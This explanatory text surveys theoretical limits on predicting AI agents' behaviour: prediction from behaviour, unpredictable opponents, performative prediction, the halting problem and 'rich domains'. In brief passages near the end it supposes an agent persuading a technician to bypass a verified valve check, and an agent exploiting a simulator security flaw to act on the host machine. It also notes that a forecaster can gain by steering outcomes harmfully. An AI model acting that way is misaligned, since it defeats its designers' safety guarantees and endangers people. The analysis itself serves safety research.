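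A forecaster can partly check whether predictions will hold outside a simulation while still working inside it, by keeping a few opponents, maps or games out of training and testing on them afterwards. Pairing sellers with different rivals revealed a weakness that could not have appeared in the original test, where each seller faced its usual rival. The change required no new market or human traders.

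## What limits prediction outside the simulation in principle?

Testing an agent on a few held-back opponents or maps shows how it copes with them. A forecaster may also want to know how the agent will act in a setting nobody has built yet, among people who know it is there. Several theoretical arguments show that such forecasts can fail no matter how much data the forecaster collects. Each argument depends on assumptions, and a designer can sometimes avoid the limit by changing one of them.

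### Settings the agent has never faced

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) asked in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* how much a forecaster can learn from watching a competent agent. They assume the agent has a world model, an internal picture of what causes what, and always makes the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. They also assume its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where it trained. The forecaster knows the agent's utility, which is on a scale from 0 to 1, and has unlimited records of what the agent did and what followed, but can't look inside the agent.

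The environment then changes. The agent is weakly predictable if the forecaster can rule out at least one decision in the new setting, and strongly predictable if the forecaster can rule out all but one.

In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. There are five equally common types of patient:

| Patient type | Blood pressure on target? | Recovers with A? | Recovers with B? |
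|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | no | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | no | no | no |

The AI will now treat patients who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to the target. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4. But the records contain no patients of types 2, 3 and 5 with blood pressure on target, so we can't tell from the records what the AI expects for these patients. It might believe that B would work for types 3 and 5 and A for none of the three, and so expect B to cure 80% of all patients and A 20%. It might equally believe that A would work for all three types and B for none, and so expect A to cure 80% and B 40%. Both beliefs fit every record, but the AI would choose B under the first and A under the second.

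The forecaster can still calculate how far the AI's preference could go in either direction. In the worst case for B, its cure rate is 0.4 and A's is 0.8, so B is behind by 0.4. In the worst case for A, its cure rate is 0.2 and B's is 1, so A is behind by 0.8. To rule out one treatment, the forecaster would need the other to have the higher cure rate even in its own worst case. Neither does, so the AI is not even weakly predictable.

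Theorem 1 in the paper generalises this calculation. Let z be the value that the change imposes, P(z; d) the share of training cases that already had this value when the agent took decision d, and U(z; d) the average utility in those cases. If the agent sees no other information about the case, the forecaster can rule out decision e exactly when some other decision d satisfies

P(z; d) × U(z; d) > P(z; e) × U(z; e) + 1 − P(z; e)

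The left-hand side gives d a utility of 0 in every case the records don't cover, and the right-hand side gives e a utility of 1. If the agent also sees some facts c, such as the patient's age, the condition becomes

P(c, z; d) U(c, z; d) / [P(c, z; d) + 1 − P(z; d)] > [P(c, z; e) U(c, z; e) + 1 − P(z; e)] / [P(c, z; e) + 1 − P(z; e)]

The forecast works only when the supposedly new setting was already common in training. In the medical example, 40% of patients already had the target blood pressure. With the same recovery rates among those patients, the forecaster could rule out treatment A only if such patients made up more than two-thirds of the records. If the treatment doesn't affect blood pressure, their share must be above one half, whatever the recovery rates.

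Bellot and colleagues prove in Theorem 3 that if the agent knows something has changed but nobody specifies how, the records rule out nothing. Weaker assumptions about the agent's competence also widen the range. If the agent's beliefs about the training environment can be slightly wrong, the bounds in one version of the example fall from −0.4 to −0.55 and from −0.8 to −0.88.

Theorem 2 shows that a forecaster can narrow the range by using records from several environments. For instance, if a change will fix both blood pressure and diet, a trial that fixed only diet is useful. Knowing which variables affect which others also helps. The theorems cover only forecasts from behaviour, so they don't limit a forecaster who can inspect the agent's plans. Inspecting plans more than doubled the success of forecasts for the Sokoban-playing agent.

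The model contains only one agent, so no one responds to its choice as an opponent would. The model also assumes that the agent pursues its goal competently. The language-model agents that let their energy run out in Emergence World would violate that assumption.

### Opponents whose goals are unknown

If both players of matching pennies know the stakes, each can predict that the other will show heads half the time. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Foster and Young replaced the dollar stakes with treats. For example, if both players show heads, player B buys player A an ice cream cone. Each player knows how much they like each treat, but not how much the other player likes it.

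Suppose B has alternated between tails and heads for ten rounds, and A expects tails next. A wants to match B, so a rational A will certainly show tails. But if B is also a good forecaster, B will foresee this and show heads to avoid a match, which makes A's forecast wrong. Whenever a forecast makes one player certain what to do, it gives the other player a reason not to do what was forecast.

The players could escape this loop by randomising, as they do when they know the stakes. However, a strictly rational player randomises only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected payoff. Suppose that, given B's tastes, the two are equal only if B forecasts that A will show heads with probability 0.48371… B's forecast can depend only on B's initial beliefs and the moves so far. After ten rounds there are 4¹⁰ possible histories, so B has at most about a million possible forecasts. Because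 the required probability could lie anywhere in an interval, the chance that any of these forecasts equals it exactly is zero.

James Jordan used this argument in 1993 for players who care only about the next round. Foster and Young extended the result to players who plan ahead, whatever their initial beliefs and however they learn from each other's actions. If the uncertainty about payoffs is small enough, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium. According to the published abstract, forecasts differ substantially from the true probabilities "a positive fraction of the time", so every forecast need not be bad.

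Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had reached a more hopeful conclusion in 1993. As Foster and Young summarise it, rational players learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs give the opponent's actual strategy some positive probability, however small, which is called a "grain of truth". Evidence can then gradually raise that probability, which it could not do if the probability started at zero.

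John Nachbar objected that this condition is hard to meet. Suppose each player believes that the other is tossing a biased coin and tries to learn the bias. For almost any estimate of the bias, a player's best reply is to show heads for certain or tails for certain, and this reply changes with the estimate. Neither player is tossing a coin, so each player's belief rules out what the other is doing.

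The two theorems are compatible, and together they imply that in Foster and Young's games, at least one player's beliefs almost always lack the grain of truth. Their proof assumes unusually strict players, who never choose an action that is even slightly worse than another. It doesn't cover agents that learn by multiplicative weights, which keep randomising when two actions are nearly equally good, though their learning may still be chaotic. The theorem is also about what the players themselves can predict, and Foster and Young point out that an outside observer may still find regular patterns, such as average play that approaches an equilibrium.

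### Forecasts that change what they predict

Even a forecaster who isn't a player can affect the outcome by publishing a forecast. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Suppose that when the bank predicts a default probability of p for a group of borrowers, the true probability becomes 0.6 + 0.2p. If the bank starts by predicting 50%, 70% of the borrowers will default. If it retrains its model on the new data and predicts 70%, 74% will default. Retraining again raises the rate to 74.8%, and further rounds bring it closer to 75%. A prediction of 75% produces a default rate of 75%, so retraining returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

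Another prediction can have a smaller error than the stable one. If the bank predicts an 83% chance of default, about 77% of borrowers default. The prediction is too high, but it moves the default rate further from 50%, the rate at which outcomes are hardest to predict. The average squared error is about 0.183, compared with 0.1875 for the stable prediction. A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy can therefore gain by steering people, even in a harmful direction.

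Sometimes no stable prediction exists. For example, a traffic app's users might all avoid a road if the app puts the probability of a jam there at one half or more, and all take it otherwise. High forecasts would then prevent jams and low ones would cause them, so if the app retrained after each day, its forecasts would alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if predictions influence the data weakly enough, specifically if εβ/γ is below 1. Here ε limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit, β limits how sharply the slope of the error that training minimises can change, and γ is the minimum curvature of that error. In the bank example εβ/γ is 0.2, so each retraining removes four-fifths of the remaining distance to 75%.

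The proof also assumes that people always respond to a given model in the same way. If the bank introduces the same model twice, it must get the same distribution of borrowers and defaults both times. This assumption would fail if people learned how the model works in between.

### When the influence is strong

Finding a stable model becomes much harder once the model's influence on the data passes the threshold of 1. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that the problem is then PPAD-complete, so it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general-sum game. This holds even when the influence is only slightly above 1 and the data respond linearly to the model. A stable model may still exist, since the result is only about computing time.

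Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid this difficulty in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* by letting the forecaster pick at random from several models. They prove that if a learning method's regret per round approaches zero in the long run, choosing with equal probability among all the models it has produced becomes stable. They assume nothing about how people respond to predictions, and their proof extends to several forecasters who influence the same data.

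The traffic app's forecasts can be nearly stable in this sense and still be useless to drivers. Suppose the app forecasts a 49% chance of a jam on half of all days and 51% on the rest. Jams then happen on exactly the days with the lower forecast, so the squared error is 0.51² ≈ 0.26 every day. In hindsight, the best single forecast for the same days would have been 50%, with an error of 0.25, so the mixture is nearly stable. But this comparison leaves out how drivers respond to forecasts. If the app had forecast 50% every day, there would have been no jams.

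Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the question to 1928, when the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that forecasts can influence outcomes and still be correct on average. Perdomo shows that an algorithm can find such forecasts efficiently, even without knowing how people will respond. These forecasts can be calibrated, which means that events with a forecast of 30% happen 30% of the time.

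Perdomo also proves that calibrated forecasts can be useless. Suppose a bank is certain to fail if its published chance of failure is above 50%, because depositors panic, and certain to survive if it is below 50%. At exactly 50%, the bank fails half the time. A forecast of 50% is then perfectly calibrated but has the largest squared error of any forecast, 0.25. Forecasts of 0% and 100% would both come true every time, so the forecaster can't use accuracy to choose between them, even though the bank survives if the forecast is 0% and fails if it is 100%.

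Some outcomes also depend on things that the forecast can't affect. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies a video site that gives more prominence to videos it expects people to watch longer. Suppose a video's quality accounts for 4 minutes of watch time, and every predicted minute adds another 3. If the site first predicts 0 minutes, its next predictions are 4, 16, 52 and so on without limit. Hardt adds a penalty for large predictions. With a penalty of 6, each new prediction is (4 + 3 × the last one)/7, and the predictions settle at 1 minute.

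The real watch time is then 7 minutes, so the settled prediction is far too low. A video with twice the quality would get a prediction of 2 minutes and a watch time of 14, so the site would still rank the videos correctly. No forecast could be accurate in this example, because a forecast of f minutes leads to a watch time of 4 + 3f, which is larger than f for every possible watch time f. Retraining can therefore settle on predictions that are inaccurate but still contain useful information about quality.

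### Can an agent model everyone who will respond to it?

Performative prediction usually treats the public as a single response to the model. Trivedi and colleagues are concerned with many people, institutions and AI systems that each adapt for their own reasons. They define endogenous non-stationarity as a change in the transition rule or the reward that happens because others adapt to the deployed policy π. In symbols,

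P_π(s′ | s, a) ≠ P(s′ | s, a) or R_π(s, a) ≠ R(s, a)

Here P includes how the other agents behave. Trivedi and colleagues define the train-test-deploy gap as J_train(π) − J_deploy(π), where J is the expected total reward. J_train uses historical data, and J_deploy uses the conditions the policy itself creates.

For example, suppose an agent sends a share x of a delivery firm's vans down a quiet road, and the firm estimates from historical data that this saves 10x minutes per van. Other drivers notice and change their own routes, which adds 15x² minutes per van. The real saving is 10x − 15x² minutes, which peaks at about 1.7 when a third of the vans take the road, but the training score keeps rising as more vans take it. If all the vans take it, the firm expects to save 10 minutes per van but loses 5, a gap of 15 minutes.

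Trivedi and colleagues call a policy self-undermining when changes that improve its training score reduce its score in deployment. Their proof assumes that others adapt strongly and in ways that harm the agent. But adaptation can also help the agent. For example, if other drivers learned to let the vans pass, the agent would score higher in deployment than in training.

An obvious response is to build an agent that predicts how everyone will adapt. Trivedi and colleagues give several reasons why they think this would fail, even for a very capable system:

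- Deployment on a large scale creates situations that have never existed, so there is no record of how people behave in them.
- People who know that a system predicts them can respond to the prediction.
- The number of joint behaviours grows too fast to model, and treating the others as fixed brings back the original mistake.

An agent that models other agents also has to model their models of it, and so on. Trivedi and colleagues argue that the agent must stop at some level, and that stopping means again treating some agent as fixed. They cite financial markets, where decades of better models haven't produced reliable long-range forecasts because traders act on any pattern they find.

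Work on performative prediction weakens part of this argument. A chain of mutual responses can end at a point where the forecast and the response agree, as the bank's did at 75%, and the forecaster can find that point without following every step. But the methods for finding it need many rounds in which the forecaster deploys a model, observes the response and tries again. They help little when the first deployment does lasting damage or changes how people will respond to the next one. The lack of records is therefore a stronger objection than the chain of mutual modelling.

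Trivedi and colleagues also object that even a system that could predict everyone's response would leave people without a say in decisions that affect them.

### What the halting problem rules out

No program can correctly predict what every agent will do from its code alone. Suppose a program called Forecaster could always tell from an agent's code whether the agent will ever open a certain valve. A programmer could then write an agent that runs Forecaster on the agent's own code, opens the valve if the answer is "no", and leaves it shut if the answer is "yes". Either answer would be wrong, so Forecaster can't exist. This argument is a version of Turing's proof about halting, which Henry Rice extended in 1953 to every non-trivial question about what a program computes.

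The argument applies only if Forecaster must handle every possible program, always give an answer and never make a mistake. Safety engineers don't need all three, because they can choose to build a program that is easy to check. For example, if an agent can open the valve only through a short piece of code that blocks the command when the pressure is above 5 bar, the engineers can prove that no command from the agent will open it above that pressure.

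A checker may also return "don't know". It could approve only the programs it can prove safe and reject the rest. This would exclude the agent that does the opposite of what its forecaster predicts, along with some harmless programs. Many compilers work this way, rejecting code that might mix up numbers and text even if it never would when run.

For a neural network that performs a fixed number of operations and stops, the number of possible inputs is a bigger obstacle than undecidability. Running the network shows what it does with any given input, but even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰ possible versions, so a proof has to cover many of them at once. The designer also has to define the harm precisely, which is easier for a valve that must stay shut than for an agent that must never mislead anyone.

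### When nobody can list the possible moves

Every proof of this kind assumes that the description of the system is complete. The proof about the valve covers commands that pass through the code, but not an agent that persuades a technician to open the valve by hand. Yudkowsky uses the term "rich domain" for an environment that is too large and irregular for us to search, and whose known rules don't let us rule out unknown ways of reaching a goal. Chess is also too large to search, but its rules define every legal move, whereas we have no complete list of the actions possible outside the game.

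In computer memory, for example, researchers showed in 2014 that reading the same rows of a chip over and over can flip bits in neighbouring rows. A program can therefore change data it has no permission to write, which programmers had assumed was impossible. The computer's formal rules didn't include this move, but the physical chip allowed it. Someone could have correctly proved a program safe under those rules, and the program could still have been unsafe on the real machine.

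Unknown moves make forecasting harder than unknown probabilities do. In the medical example, the forecaster knew that the AI would choose A or B. If the AI could also invent a treatment nobody had thought of, the forecaster couldn't calculate a worst case for it.

Well-tested physical laws apply even to moves that nobody has thought of, so a forecaster can be confident that an agent won't send a message faster than light. Knowing an agent's goal and skill may also be enough to predict that it will succeed, as with Kasparov's win, but that prediction does little to help a designer who wants to prevent that success.

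### Which of these limits would bind inside a simulation?

A designer who controls the simulator can build the new setting and run the agent in it. The limit that Bellot and colleagues found therefore matters only when someone has records of the agent but can't run it, or when the designer hasn't thought to build the setting.

Foster and Young's limit applies to players inside a simulation as well as outside it. The designer is better placed to predict behavior than the players are, because the designer wrote the rewards. This advantage is smaller with language-model agents because, although the code may give credits for work, the designer doesn't know how much credits influence the model's behavior compared with everything else in its prompt.

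A forecast has performative effects when it changes the behavior it predicts. In a simulation, this happens only if the forecast reaches the agents. The designer can keep it secret, or announce a different forecast in each run, erase the agents' memories between runs, and measure each response. A bank can't rerun the same month with a different published forecast, and its customers remember earlier forecasts.

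A forecaster with enough time can predict a deterministic simulation with fixed memory by running it, so the halting problem doesn't rule out prediction in this case. If each agent must act within a fixed number of steps, an agent could make this method fail only by running the forecaster's program within that limit.

Rich domains also limit prediction to some extent inside simulations. Box surfing surprised the programmers of hide-and-seek even though they had listed every basic action, but they could at least find the cause in the code and change it. If an agent found a security flaw in the simulator, it could take actions on the computer running the simulation, and the Markov game's list of actions would no longer include everything the agent could do.
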